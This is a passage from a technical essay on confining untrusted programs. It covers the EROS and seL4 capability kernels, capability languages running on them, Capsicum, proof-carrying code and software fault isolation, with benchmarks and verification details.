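The set on the right includes indirect effects, such as asking another process to write to a file. The result holds for sequences of operations of any length. So a new process with only safe capabilities and those the user has authorised can't alter anything outside its compartment without authorisation. If it can't alter anything the author can see, it can't send the author a message. The constructor therefore needs to make only a few checks, before the program starts.

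The proof is about the model and doesn't show that the EROS kernel, then written mostly in C++, follows the model's rules. If a programmer had left a permission check out of the kernel, the proof would still be valid but the system would be insecure. The model also excludes covert channels. Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales (2002) list "formal proof of confinement" among EROS's features, which readers could easily mistake for a proof about the running system.

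The proof is still useful because it rules out a kind of design flaw that careful programming could not fix. If the design had allowed a series of harmless-looking operations to open a route to the author, even a perfect implementation would have leaked information.

### How fast EROS was in 1999

Moving services out of the kernel makes programs exchange more messages, and people often assumed this would make a system slow. In 1999, Shapiro, Smith and Farber compared EROS with Linux on a 400 MHz Pentium II with 192 megabytes of memory. Lower figures are better.

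| Operation | Linux 2.2.5 | EROS |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest possible system call | 0.7 µs | 1.6 µs |
| Handling a page fault | 67 µs (version 2.0.34) | 3.67 µs |
| Adding memory to a program | 31.74 µs | 20.42 µs |
| Switching between processes | 1.26 µs | 1.19 µs |
| Creating a process | 1.92 ms | 0.664 ms |
| Sending a short message through a pipe | 8.34 µs | 5.66 µs |
| Sending a gigabyte through a pipe | 3.85 s | 3.56 s |

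EROS was faster than Linux at everything except the simplest system call, which took more than twice as long. Process creation is probably the most relevant row for confinement, since the constructor makes a new process for each job, and EROS did this in about a third of the time Linux took. The page-fault figure for Linux comes from an older version because a temporary bug had made the newer one slower.

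Shapiro and colleagues compared EROS with L4, a small kernel designed for speed. Sending a message between processes took 640 processor cycles in EROS and 454 in L4. EROS messages could carry capabilities, and the EROS kernel saved all of a process's registers, while L4 saved most of them. They connected this difference in saved registers with covert channels. They ranked security first among their priorities and performance fifth.

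These tests time single operations and don't show how fast a complete application would run. That would have been hard to measure in June 1999, when Shapiro (1999) described EROS as "quite fast" but with "minimal applications".

### seL4 and proof about running code

seL4 is a capability kernel from the L4 family, and the first kernel whose code somebody has formally proved correct. It has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes several proofs that build on one another.

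The original seL4 proof, from 2009, shows that the kernel's C code does what its specification says. This rules out buffer overflows, crashes and other common errors in the kernel. But a specification can be insecure, so later proofs show that seL4's specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved limits on what a program can write and on how its authority can grow. The limit on authority is the closest equivalent to Shapiro and Weber's result, and it applies to the kernel's actual code. A further step shows that the compiled machine code matches the C, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

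The first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. The proofs now run to well over a million lines. Heiser says that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a kernel with a specification ten times as large would take about a hundred times the work. This gives designers a reason to keep a kernel small, whatever its rate of bugs per line. A small kernel isn't enough to make a system secure, however, and Heiser also points to critical vulnerabilities in systems built on commercial microkernels such as QNX.

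The proofs assume that the hardware works as specified and that a small amount of assembly code and the start-up code are correct. They also don't cover every version of the kernel. In 2024, the seL4 project had verified 18 of 32 configurations. By late 2026, the position was roughly as follows:

- **64-bit Arm processors.** In March 2026, the confidentiality proof was still unfinished. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* later announced that the company Proofcraft had completed it. Barry (2026) explained in September that the work needed new techniques, because some registers can keep their contents when the processor switches between programs.
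- **Compiled code.** Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists proofs for 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) and 64-bit RISC-V. Users of 64-bit Arm apparently still have to trust the C compiler.
- **Several processor cores.** The proofs cover only one core. Work on a version for several is in progress.
- **Control of processor time.** The version of seL4 that can strictly limit how long each program runs is not yet verified. Heiser expects this in 2027.

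seL4 doesn't include a constructor or a space bank. When it starts, it gives capabilities to all free memory to a single initial process, which decides what everyone else gets. A developer who wanted EROS's verdict on seL4 would have to write the constructor as an ordinary program, and the kernel's proofs wouldn't cover it. Many seL4 systems avoid the problem by fixing the connections between programs in advance. This suits a car or a drone better than a computer whose user installs new software every week.

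### Linux flaws that a small kernel would have contained

The 40% figure mentioned earlier comes from a study by Biggs and colleagues of all 115 Linux kernel flaws rated critical by late 2017. They imagined an operating system with all of Linux's functions, built on seL4 with each service in its own process, running a bug-free application that needed the network, disk storage and the display. For each flaw, two of the researchers independently judged what an attacker could still do to that application, and the third settled disagreements. They excluded three flaws for lack of information.

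| Effect of the different design | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed, even with an unverified small kernel | 33 | 29% |
| Removed if the kernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but could still expose or corrupt some data | 43 | 38% |
| Unchanged | 5 | 4% |

One of the flaws removed was in a driver for wireless devices. An attacker who sent a malformed packet might be able to run code inside the Linux kernel. In the imagined system, the same attack would take over only the driver's process, which the application didn't use. One of the unchanged flaws was in a phone's touchscreen driver. It let an attacker replace the software that runs before the kernel starts, and a verified kernel can't protect itself from that.

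Of the 43 flaws in the fourth row, the full list of results marks only 16 as threats to confidentiality, which matters most for confinement. Adding the five unchanged flaws gives 21 out of 112, or about 19%, that could still expose the application's data.

The results assume that an application protects itself from the services it uses, for example by encrypting its files. Biggs and colleagues call this a best case. The assumption matters for one file-system flaw, which their discussion counts only as a threat to availability because a well-designed application would have encrypted its data. Their full list also marks the flaw as a threat to confidentiality and integrity. They estimate a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points, which wouldn't cover this kind of error.

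The study's numbers are also weaker evidence about sandboxes than they appear, because severity ratings are higher for flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network. A hostile tax program is already on the machine and needs a flaw it can reach from there. On a capability kernel, it couldn't send a message to the file system or the network without a capability. The benefit for confined programs could therefore be larger than the study found, but nobody has measured it.

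### What confinement leaves open

Covert channels are the main gap. In the example, the constructor approves read-only access to the author's table of tax rates. But the tax program can choose which pages of the table to read, and the kernel then loads them into memory. If the author's own program reads the same pages, it can time each read to learn whether the page was already in memory, and so receive the bank statement one bit at a time. Rajunas and colleagues acknowledged this channel in KeyKOS and thought that other activity on the machine would tend to obscure it, although Lampson had noted that a suitable code can make a noisy channel reliable. Rajunas and colleagues also observed that giving programs an artificial clock would close the channels that depend on timing.

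seL4's proofs don't yet rule out timing channels either. Sison (2026) describes continuing work to prove that the kernel provides time protection, which means preventing one program's activity from affecting the speed of another. The kernel can't do this alone. The proof will apply only to processors that provide suitable operations for it, such as a way to clear the traces that one program leaves in the hardware before the next one runs.

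Hardware faults can defeat any of these kernels. Heiser gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads memory so intensively that neighbouring bits flip. A flipped bit in a memory map or a capability could give a program access that nobody granted.

Device drivers are a security risk even outside the kernel. In the early 2000s, EROS's developers decided to move the last drivers out of the kernel, so that a bug in one would no longer give an attacker control of everything. But a disk driver still handles the data that programs save, and many devices can write directly to memory, bypassing the processor's checks. Separate hardware called an IOMMU can restrict which memory a device may reach. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, relies on an IOMMU when it runs unmodified Linux drivers in virtual machines. It also has its own, much simpler drivers, including one for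 an Ethernet controller that has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux version.

Confinement also can't stop a program from misusing access that the user meant to give it. If the user lets the tax program edit the bank statement, the program can ruin the file. It can also hide information about the statement in its answer. A whole number below a million can carry almost 20 bits, so if the user sends the result to the program's author, perhaps to ask why it looks wrong, the last few digits could reveal some of that information.

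## Running a small language runtime on a capability kernel

EROS confines programs without relying on any language runtime. If a tax program takes over its own runtime, it can reach only what its compartment holds, so a large runtime doesn't seem to weaken this confinement. Miller and several others have still wanted to run a small capability language on a capability kernel, because a user may want to protect things that the kernel's boundary doesn't cover.

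### Three arrangements

Suppose an accountancy firm runs tax programs for a hundred customers. The programs come from different authors, and each uses a date library by another author. The firm could load everything into one large runtime on an ordinary operating system. It could also move that runtime into a single compartment on a capability kernel, or use the kernel to give each customer's program its own compartment with its own copy of a small runtime.

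The firm always has to trust the hardware, the kernel and the code that starts the programs. The table shows what else it has to trust.

| What the firm wants to protect | Large runtime, ordinary system | Large runtime in one compartment | Small runtime in each of many compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's other files, from any tax program | The large runtime and its libraries | Nothing else | Nothing else |
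| One customer's statement, from another customer's program | The large runtime and its libraries | The large runtime and its libraries | Nothing else |
| A customer's tax calculation, from the date library it uses | The large runtime and its libraries | The large runtime and its libraries | The small runtime and its libraries |

Enclosing the large runtime is probably the easiest improvement, since the firm can keep its existing programs if the runtime works on the new kernel. This protects the firm's other files but doesn't protect customers from one another.

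If the large runtime is V8 and the small one is QuickJS, the firm would trust about 1/25 as much engine code in the bottom row.

### Why the runtime still matters inside a compartment

The firm could also put a copy of V8 in each of the hundred compartments. The kernel would keep the statements apart just as well as with QuickJS, so the top two rows of the table give no reason to prefer a small runtime. The bottom row does, because the kernel can't enforce a boundary between a program and a library in the same process.

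Miller argues in *A Taxonomy of Security Issues for understanding language-based security and modularity* that programs need finer boundaries even when process boundaries are solid, and compares the common opposing view to thinking that people who live in houses don't need skin. NPM, which distributes JavaScript packages, estimates that 97% of the code in an average JavaScript application comes from other people's packages. Each package could in theory run in its own process, but Miller considers this obviously unrealistic. A tax program, for example, might call a date library thousands of times and exchange objects with it at each call.

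If the program and the library share a runtime that enforces capability rules, the library receives only the dates that the program passes to it. A type-safety bug in the runtime could give the library the whole bank statement. If the compartment had no way to send data out, the library still couldn't leak the statement, but it could change the tax due.

A bug in the runtime does more harm when the compartment has more access. Suppose the firm gives a compartment both a bank statement and a network connection for looking up exchange rates. A small trusted module in the compartment holds the connection and passes only numbers to the tax program. The kernel lets the compartment use both the statement and the connection, so only the runtime stops the tax program from taking the connection and sending the statement over it. The firm could avoid relying on the runtime for this by putting the module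 in another compartment, but this would require more messages between compartments.

The attacker may not have written the tax program. Anyone who sends the customer money can usually put some text in the payment reference, which appears on the statement. If the runtime's text library mishandles that text, the sender might take over an honest tax program and alter its answer. The kernel could not detect this, because the process would still only be reading its own file and returning a number.

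#### What a boundary inside a process can protect

Miller distinguishes three kinds of protection:

- **Integrity** means that one object can't alter another without permission. A capability language can enforce this between objects of any size.
- **Availability** means that a program can keep working. Objects that share a thread can't protect this at all, because an infinite loop in the date library stops the whole tax program.
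- **Confidentiality** means that nobody can infer information they aren't supposed to have. Boundaries inside a process are weaker here, because the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre, which let a program infer hidden data by timing operations, leak more within a process than between processes.

Running out of memory is also an availability problem. E groups its objects into vats, which resemble processes, and any object in a vat can use up the memory that the others need. Miller explains in his thesis that a vat is the smallest practical unit for resource limits. A kernel can limit each compartment's memory and, in some cases, its processor time.

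A language runtime can sometimes protect confidentiality in a way that an ordinary process boundary doesn't, by withholding the clock. A date library, for example, doesn't need to measure how long anything takes, so Hardened JavaScript can deny it the clock and other sources of changing information. The library then can't read a timing channel even if the processor leaks. This works only if the runtime is correct, since a library that could run its own machine code might find another clock. It also doesn't stop a hostile tax program from sending information by varying its load on the machine, because the receiver may be a program outside the compartment with its own clock.

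#### What the runtime needs from the compartment

Large runtimes usually expect files, threads, clocks and network connections, which someone has to supply or imitate on a capability kernel. Many systems fall back on POSIX, the standard set of Unix calls, to control access at run time, according to an Australian National University seminar abstract on capability languages for seL4 (ANU, 2023). This brings back ambient authority inside the compartment, where a program can open anything the POSIX layer can reach, though the compartment's capabilities still limit that layer. A small runtime that needs only memory, one input and one output can do without such a layer.

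#### The cost of copies

Each of the firm's hundred compartments needs a runtime. Around 2000, the developers of KaffeOS, a Java virtual machine (JVM) from the University of Utah, ran servlets, which are Java programs that answer web requests, in separate copies of IBM's JVM on a PC with 256 megabytes of memory. Each copy took about 2 megabytes at start-up, and its heap could grow to 8 megabytes. When the developers tried to start 100 copies, the machine became unusable.

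KaffeOS avoids the copies by providing processes inside one JVM. Each process has its own heap and its own limits, and the JVM counts the time spent collecting a process's garbage as that process's own CPU time. A write barrier checks each reference a program stores and blocks any that would point from one process's heap to another's. The JVM can therefore reclaim all of a process's memory when the process ends. The processes share about 430 of the roughly 600 classes in the core libraries.

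The developers tested these limits with a servlet that kept allocating memory and never released it. The other servlets on KaffeOS ran at about the same speed as before. When all the servlets ran in one IBM JVM, the attack corrupted their shared data and sometimes crashed the JVM. KaffeOS was at most 11% slower than Kaffe, the open-source JVM it builds on, but IBM's JVM was two to five times as fast as Kaffe. KaffeOS also leaves the whole JVM in the trusted computing base, because only type safety separates its processes.

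A kernel can reduce the memory used by copies of the runtime by mapping one read-only copy of its code into every compartment. Each compartment still needs separate memory for its program's heap and usually for the machine code from a JIT compiler. Even the built-in objects can add significant overhead. In *Frozen Realms*, Miller (2016) considers the overhead too high to give each small part of a JavaScript program its own set. Sharing the code may also open a covert channel, as sharing the tax table did on EROS.

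The arguments for a small runtime therefore apply to different designs. If the firm puts many programs and capabilities in each compartment, each runtime has a lot to protect, so the number of lines that could contain a bug matters most. If it uses many narrow compartments, each runtime protects little, and memory use matters more. A runtime with little code may still use a lot of memory, so the firm would have to measure both.

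### E on EROS

In his thesis, Miller calls a language implementation or kernel a platform. Every program that runs on a platform depends on it, so the platform is a central point of failure. Miller thought the main way to make a serious flaw less likely was to make the platform "smaller and cleaner". E's main implementation ran on the JVM, which was neither small nor clean.

In *The ENative Project*, Miller warned that E would not give anyone strong assurance of security with Java in the TCB. Java was also unavailable on EROS, so E needed another runtime to work there. ENative was to be a small implementation of Kernel-E in C++, inspired by the simple C implementation of Python. Miller called it the best hope for a "very small but practical TCB for E".

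Combining E and EROS would have applied similar rules to objects in E and processes in EROS. A runtime could represent each kernel capability as an ordinary E object and turn calls on that object into kernel messages. Programmers could then give another compartment access in much the same way as they gave another object access. ANU suggests that a capability language could similarly make seL4's capabilities available to programs.

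ENative reached 938 lines of code and comments. It had a mechanism for calling objects, but no compiler and few of the basic data types, and it couldn't run any interesting benchmarks. Its size is therefore a poor guide to how large a complete runtime would have been. Miller had no time to continue and asked for a volunteer to take over. In the 2003 message to the Squeak developers, Miller mentioned that E's developers had "made a start" on a C++ version of the Kernel-E virtual machine, which was probably ENative.

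There is no evidence that E ever ran on EROS. In *Questions about KeyKOS*, Schnabel (2019) asked whether anyone had connected several KeyKOS systems. Miller replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried this with any kernel in the family, including EROS, CapROS, Coyotos and seL4. He had "dreamed" of doing it with E on KeyKOS, and now dreamed of using seL4 and Dr. SES, a distributed form of secure JavaScript. The question was about links between machines, but Miller would probably have mentioned it if he had known of E running on one of these kernels on a single machine.

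The two projects were in close contact, since Shapiro supervised Miller's thesis. Lack of time and money seems a more likely explanation than a technical obstacle, though nobody got far enough to find out. In the same discussion, Shapiro said people had written too few applications for KeyKOS, EROS and Coyotos to compare them sensibly with other systems.

People later had the same idea for JavaScript. When seL4 became open source in 2014, Connolly (2014) wondered in *Capability Security Advances* what it would take to run Node on it without a Linux kernel in between. That would have combined a small kernel with a very large runtime. Webb (2022), in *Looking for 'active' ocap languages (Jessie?) for seL4 research project*, listed JavaScript engines that might work on seL4 and added XS, a small engine, on Miller's recommendation. Agoric has run XS in separate processes, which resembles the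 arrangement with many small runtimes, but on an ordinary operating system.

In late 2023, ANU was still surveying possible languages for seL4, including E and secure JavaScript. It warned that their implementations can depend on many layers of software, which would defeat much of the purpose.

### Systems that people did build

Several working systems have some of the features that E on EROS would have had. They differ mainly in whether the kernel, the language runtime or both keep programs apart.

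#### Scheme 48

*A Security Kernel Based on the Lambda-Calculus* (Rees, 1996) largely removes the distinction between a runtime and a kernel. Its security kernel, W7, consists of the lambda-calculus, a mathematical notation for defining and using functions, with a few additions for changeable objects, protected data types and access to hardware. Rees built Scheme 48, a complete implementation of the Scheme programming language, on top of W7.

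Every W7 procedure combines a program with an environment, which is the set of objects the program can refer to. A caller can run the procedure and pass objects to it, but can't reach the objects in its environment. The procedure can't reach the caller's environment either.

In Rees's example, Bart offers Lisa a program that sorts numbers. Lisa wants to sort credit card numbers and worries that the program will email them to Bart. W7 has an operation that combines a program with a chosen set of objects, so Lisa can give Bart's program an environment with no means of sending email. The EROS constructor limits a new process in a similar way, but W7 does this inside a language. Rees also kept shared global state to a minimum, and none of Scheme 48's run-time modules changes a global variable.

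Scheme 48 ran on Cornell University's mobile robots with no other operating system, and it supported a secure multi-user environment on workstations. These uses show that a small capability runtime can do practical work with very little software underneath it. But the robots had no second layer of protection, so a memory error in Scheme 48's virtual machine could have exposed everything.

#### Van Doorn's Java machine

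The opposite approach is to use hardware boundaries inside a Java program. In the system that van Doorn (2000), in *A Secure Java Virtual Machine*, describes, the administrator assigns groups of Java classes to separate hardware compartments. A trusted component called the Java Nucleus manages them:

1. When a class calls a function in another compartment, the Nucleus checks whether the caller's compartment may use that function.
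2. If the call is allowed, the kernel switches to the other compartment.
3. If the call passes a reference to an object, the Nucleus makes the object's memory available to the receiver when the receiver first uses it.
4. A single garbage collector tracks references in all the compartments and withdraws the memory when the receiver no longer needs it.

Existing Java programs can run unchanged unless they break the administrator's policy. The kernel had about 11,000 lines and the Nucleus about 22,000, including comments. The total is roughly an eighth of Appel and Wang's count for Hotspot. The total excludes the bytecode verifier, because the hardware keeps the compartments apart even if a program breaks Java's type rules.

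For convenience, van Doorn put the JIT compiler in the Nucleus. If the compiler produces incorrect machine code, the damage stays in the compartment that runs it. But a hostile program might make the compiler overwrite memory while compiling, which could expose every compartment. Sharing the garbage collector avoids the overhead of separate runtimes but carries a similar risk, because every compartment's security depends on it.

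The design doesn't fully confine programs in Lampson's sense. Java programs can pass references on freely, and van Doorn didn't restrict this, so that they would still work. He suggested that the Nucleus could refuse to pass on any object that the caller's compartment didn't own. The system also does nothing about covert channels.

#### CantripOS

*CantripOS*, by Tate-Gans, Leffler and Yick, describes an operating system that Google developed for small devices with sensors. The OS combines seL4 with system services written entirely in Rust. Rust programs need no garbage collector or JIT compiler, so their runtime can be very small.

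The kernel confines each untrusted application to its own compartment, so the application doesn't have to be written in Rust. The application communicates with the rest of the system through a service that accepts 16 kinds of request, such as writing to a log, storing a value, setting a timer or running a machine-learning model. None of these requests opens a file or a network connection.

The target device had 4 megabytes of memory, and the developers wanted to use at most 2. The main part of the kernel took up about 92 kilobytes and the memory management service about 119. Two copies of the IBM JVM from the KaffeOS test would have filled the device's memory before either ran a program.

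CantripOS is the closest of these systems to the arrangement with many small runtimes, but it was unfinished in 2023. Its developers had modified a copy of seL4 from mid-2021 and described the result in their slides as "Not verified (yet)", so the proofs about seL4 didn't automatically apply to it. They hadn't measured the overhead of an application's requests, although each request required mapping and unmapping a page of memory. They were still looking for people to maintain versions for other hardware.

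### What the combination costs

Splitting a program among compartments replaces ordinary function calls with messages through the kernel. Van Doorn tested this with a web server in one compartment and a servlet in another. The servlet took 217 calls between compartments to produce a web page describing the user's browser. Most were to basic library classes, such as the one for building strings. If both compartments had shared the library's code, only 33 calls would have crossed the boundary.

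The table shows how long 217 calls would take on three systems. The seL4 time is based on Heiser's (2017) figure of 138 processor cycles per message and the assumption that a call needs one message in each direction.

| System | One call | 217 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Wallach and colleagues' Windows PC, 1997 | 230 µs | 50 ms |
| Van Doorn's Java machine, 50 MHz processor, 2000 | 11 µs | 2.4 ms |
| seL4, 3.4 GHz processor, 2017 | 0.08 µs | 0.02 ms |

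Much of the improvement comes from faster processors. A call took about 550 cycles on van Doorn's machine and takes about 276 on seL4, while an ordinary function call takes only a few. The seL4 figure also excludes packing and unpacking the data. So a boundary around every library would still slow many programs considerably.

Small runtimes without a JIT compiler are also slower at demanding computations. This would hardly affect the tax program, but it might make a program that processed video too slow to be useful.

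#### Programming with kernel capabilities

Capability kernels can be awkward to program. In the KeyKOS family, programs can't store capabilities in main memory, a limitation Shapiro (2025) calls painful in *Hardware Coyotos variant?*. A C program normally passes function arguments on the stack, which is in main memory, so it can't pass capabilities the same way. Shapiro says this makes it "really hard" to build libraries that handle capabilities. EROS and its successors added special pages for capabilities, which helped but didn't make the work easy. Warg and Lackorzynski, at the Technical University of Dresden, found that programming on a capability system differs considerably from ordinary programming, and built a C++ framework to help.

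These difficulties are partly a reason to use a language runtime, which could keep track of where each capability is stored and let the programmer handle it as an ordinary object. Somebody would have to write that part of the runtime correctly, but application programmers wouldn't have to repeat the work.

#### Missing libraries and few users

Existing software is a bigger obstacle. *EROS*, an entry in the handbook *Apache: The Definitive Guide*, calls the system very promising but says adapting existing code to use its capabilities properly is "almost impossible". In 1999, EROS still lacked software for internet connections, and Shapiro listed adding it as one of the next two critical steps. A new runtime also needs its own libraries, and a new kernel needs drivers unless it can borrow them from Linux, as LionsOS does.

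In a 2003 exchange with the programmer Robert Withers, Miller proposed a gradual way to replace Squeak's libraries. Squeak's developers would build a small new virtual machine beside the old one, and objects in each could call objects in the other. Untrusted programs would run only on the new machine. The old machine and its libraries would at first be "a very large TCB", which the developers would shrink by rewriting one library at a time. People could use the system before its libraries were complete, but they would have to trust the old code until somebody replaced it. Miller didn't think separate memory for each machine would add much, so this plan relied on the language more than on a kernel.

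A runtime with few users may also have more undiscovered bugs per line than V8. Narrow compartments limit the harm from those bugs, and seL4's proofs reduce reliance on testing for the kernel. Neither helps with the code that starts the compartments and decides what each one receives, which the firm would probably have to write itself.

### Capsicum

Capsicum avoids most of these drawbacks by adding capabilities to an existing Unix system. Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010) describe a version for FreeBSD, an open-source descendant of Unix, in *Capsicum*. They decided against using a microkernel or making programs do everything by sending messages.

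A process gives up its ambient authority by calling `cap_enter`. From then on, neither it nor any process it creates can open a file by its absolute path, look up other processes or connect to a network address of its choice. The process can't undo this. It can still use the file descriptors it already has and any that other processes send to it.

Ordinary file descriptors are too permissive for confining untrusted code. A program with a read-only descriptor can still change some of the file's permissions. Capsicum therefore lets a program wrap a descriptor in a capability that lists which of about 60 rights its holder has. The kernel checks these rights in the function that turns a descriptor's number into a file. The designers changed that function to require every caller to state the rights it needs, which let the C compiler identify any callers they had missed.

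A capability can also cover a whole folder, with `..` forbidden in file paths. The designers considered blocking `..` only at the top of the folder, but two sandboxed programs working together could then have escaped by moving folders while the kernel was following a path.

To run the tax program, the firm's host program would open the bank statement, wrap it in a read-only capability, and start a new process with only that capability and a channel for the answer. The process would load QuickJS and the tax program's code, call `cap_enter`, and only then run that code. The firm would have a small runtime in each compartment and keep FreeBSD's existing drivers and libraries.

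Watson and colleagues used Capsicum to sandbox `tcpdump`, a network traffic inspector with a history of vulnerabilities, in about ten lines of code, and Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, in about 100. Chromium's sandbox on another operating system took as many as 22,000 lines of C++. Capsicum's system calls were a few percent slower than ordinary ones. Sandboxing `gzip`, the file compressor, added 2.4 milliseconds, whatever the size of the file.

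Larger programs take more work, because a programmer has to find out which files and services each part needs and make the parts communicate by messages. A program might also open a file long after it has called `cap_enter`. It is easy to leave something in memory that the sandboxed code shouldn't have, so Capsicum includes a library that starts a clean process and passes selected descriptors to it.

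The whole FreeBSD kernel, including its file systems, drivers and network code, stays in the trusted computing base. `cap_enter` puts some of that code out of a hostile program's reach. For example, it leaves available only about 30 of the roughly 3,000 settings that programs can normally read or change through one system call. But a bug in any system call the process can still make could expose the entire machine, however small the language runtime is.

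## Checking compiled code instead of trusting the compiler

Small runtimes are slow at demanding work mostly because they lack an optimising compiler. Another way to shrink the trusted computing base (TCB) is to keep the large compiler and have a small checker inspect its output. A compiler bug can still cause a wrong answer, but the checker rejects any code that could escape confinement. Java does this one stage earlier, when its bytecode verifier checks the output of the source compiler. Machine code is harder to check because it carries no types and because optimisers often remove tests that other parts of the program make unnecessary.

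### Proof-carrying code

In 1997, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, proposed that whoever supplies a program should also supply a formal proof that it is safe. The method works like this:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. It states when each instruction is safe, what the program may assume when it starts, and what must hold when it returns.
2. The supplier compiles the program and proves that the machine code obeys the policy.
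3. The host works through the machine code and computes a verification condition, a logical formula that can be proved only if the code obeys the policy.
4. The host checks that the supplier's proof really proves that formula.
5. The host runs the code as often as it likes, with no further checks.

For example, suppose the host gives the tax program a table of 100 numbers, each 8 bytes long, and lets it read those 800 bytes and nothing else. The program looks up entry `i`, a whole number that is never negative:

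```
1  if i >= 100, go to 4
2  x := memory[table + 8*i]
3  return x
4  return 0
```

The host's formula is that, for every `i`, if `i` is below 100, then the 8 bytes starting at `table + 8*i` are within the table. This is easy to prove, since the last entry, number 99, takes up bytes 792 to 799. If a faulty optimiser deletes line 1, the formula loses the condition "if `i` is below 100" and becomes false, because entry 100 would start just past the end of the table. A false formula can't be proved, so the host refuses the program. A correct optimiser could still delete line 1 if it could prove that `i` was always below 100.

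If the code contains a loop, the supplier also has to state an invariant, a condition that is true at the start of every iteration. Necula's main example is a hand-optimised assembly function that adds up the numbers in a list. The invariant for its loop is that one register holds a list of the right type and another holds an integer.

The host doesn't need to know who wrote the program or check a digital signature. If an attacker changes the code or the proof, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the changed program is also safe. Finding the proof is the hard part, and the supplier does it only once.

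The host still has to trust the software that computes the formula. Special J, the Java system in Appel and Wang's count, used a 1,400-line proof checker and 700 lines of logical rules, but 23,000 lines to compute verification conditions. The rules also need to be sound. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) reports that a full-scale system needed about a thousand fairly complex typing rules, and that nobody had a machine-checked proof that such a set was sound.

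### What became of the foundational target

Foundational proof-carrying code, the Princeton project with the 3,600-line design target, took both the typing rules and the formula generator out of the TCB. The host trusts only basic logic and arithmetic, a description of the processor, and a definition of safety. The description says, for instance, that an addition changes one register and leaves all the other registers and the memory alone. If *r* stands for the contents of the registers and *m* for the contents of memory, the definition of safety is:

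(*r*, *m*) is safe if, for every state (*r*′, *m*′) that the program can reach from it, there is a legal next state (*r*″, *m*″)

A read outside the permitted range has no legal next state, so a program that could make one is unsafe. The supplier must prove everything else from these foundations, including any typing rules the compiler relied on.

Appel and Wang's target allowed 2,650 lines for the checker and the specification. The finished version had 2,668.

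| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Rules of logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| How the Sparc processor encodes instructions | 460 |
| What each instruction does | 1,005 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Parser for the rules and definitions | 428 |
| Rest of the proof checker | 375 |

More than half of the trusted lines describe the processor. They cover only part of the Sparc instruction set, which is inconvenient but safe, because the checker treats any other instruction as illegal. The C code uses no library functions and only two system calls, one to read the program and proof and one to exit.

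A faulty or malicious C compiler could still undermine the checker. Appel and colleagues point out that the compiled checker has only 3,900 instructions, so a person could compare them with the source by hand. They also cite a finding that the first browsers with Java had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the checker's 2,668 lines would contain nearly one such bug, but people can examine them far more thoroughly than they can examine a browser.

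By 2005, the project had a working prototype. *Interfacing Compilers, Proof Checkers, and Proofs for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Wu, 2005) describes a compiler from the core of the ML language to Sparc machine code. The checker had grown to 1,169 lines of C, and the checker and specification together came to about 3,000 trusted lines. About 165,000 lines of proof, outside the TCB, supported the typing rules, and the proof of their soundness was "nearly complete". An ordinary ML compiler took 0.49 seconds to compile one test program. The prototype took 3.0 seconds to compile it and another 2.2 to check the result.

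The project therefore missed its target for the checker and the specification by 18 lines in 2003 and by about 400 in 2005. The full target of 3,600 lines included 950 for a core runtime and support for a garbage collector, which the 2,668 lines don't cover. Wu left Java to future work, so nobody learned whether a complete Java system could be that small. Princeton University's history of the project, *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, traces its influence mainly through mathematical models of types, which researchers later used in tools for verifying programs.

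### Software fault isolation

A checker can be much simpler if it enforces a simpler property. Software fault isolation ignores types and only keeps a program inside its own part of the process's memory. Under the policy in Tan's (2017) *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation*, every read or write must fall in the program's data region, and every jump must land in its code region or at one of a few approved entry points outside, through which the program requests services from the host. The regions don't overlap, so the program can't alter its own code or run its data as code.

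The obvious way to enforce this is to compare every address with both ends of the region, but this is slow. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, replace the comparisons with two arithmetic instructions. Suppose the data region consists of all the addresses that begin with the hexadecimal digits `2A`, from `2A000000` to `2AFFFFFF`. Before each write, the compiler inserts an instruction that clears the first two digits of the address and another that sets them to `2A`:

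| | Correct program | Hostile program |
|---|---|---|
| Address the program asks for | `2A005678` | `7F001234` |
| After AND with `00FFFFFF` | `00005678` | `00001234` |
| After OR with `2A000000` | `2A005678` | `2A001234` |

The two instructions leave the correct program's address unchanged. They redirect the hostile program's write from the host's memory to the program's own data, which makes the attack harmless without detecting it.

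A hostile program might jump straight to the write and skip the masking. To prevent this, Wahbe and colleagues reserve a register for masked addresses, and the program's own code may never change it. Every write uses that register, which holds an address in the region whenever a jump can happen. They also leave unmapped guard zones on both sides of the region. If an instruction adds a small constant to a masked address and the result falls outside the region, the hardware faults, so the constant needs no masking.

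The method slowed a set of test programs by 4% on average. A call between two regions took about 0.8 microseconds on one of the test machines, more than ten times faster than any existing call between processes. When Wahbe and colleagues isolated database extensions this way, the overhead was less than a third of that of hardware isolation.

The 4% figure covers only writes and jumps. Confining these is enough to stop a buggy extension from corrupting a database, but a hostile tax program could still read the host's passwords and hide them in its answer. Confining reads as well adds more overhead, because programs read memory much more often than they write it.

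Checking is easy because each masked write is safe by itself. The checker confirms that every write and every computed jump uses a reserved register, and that only the approved instructions change those registers. As Tan notes, the tool that inserts the instructions then no longer has to be part of the TCB. Code for Intel processors needs an extra rule, because instructions vary in length and a jump into the middle of one can make the processor run instructions the checker never examined. McCamant and Morrisett solved this by dividing the code into small blocks of fixed size. No instruction crosses a block boundary, and computed jumps can land only at the start of a block. A host can check both conditions when it loads the program.

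### Native Client and RockSalt

Google brought the method to Chrome with Native Client, which ran compiled C and C++ programs in the browser. The checker for 32-bit Intel processors had fewer than 600 C statements, including the instruction decoder. Later versions, which confined writes and jumps, slowed programs by an average of less than 5% on ARM processors and less than 7% on 64-bit Intel processors.

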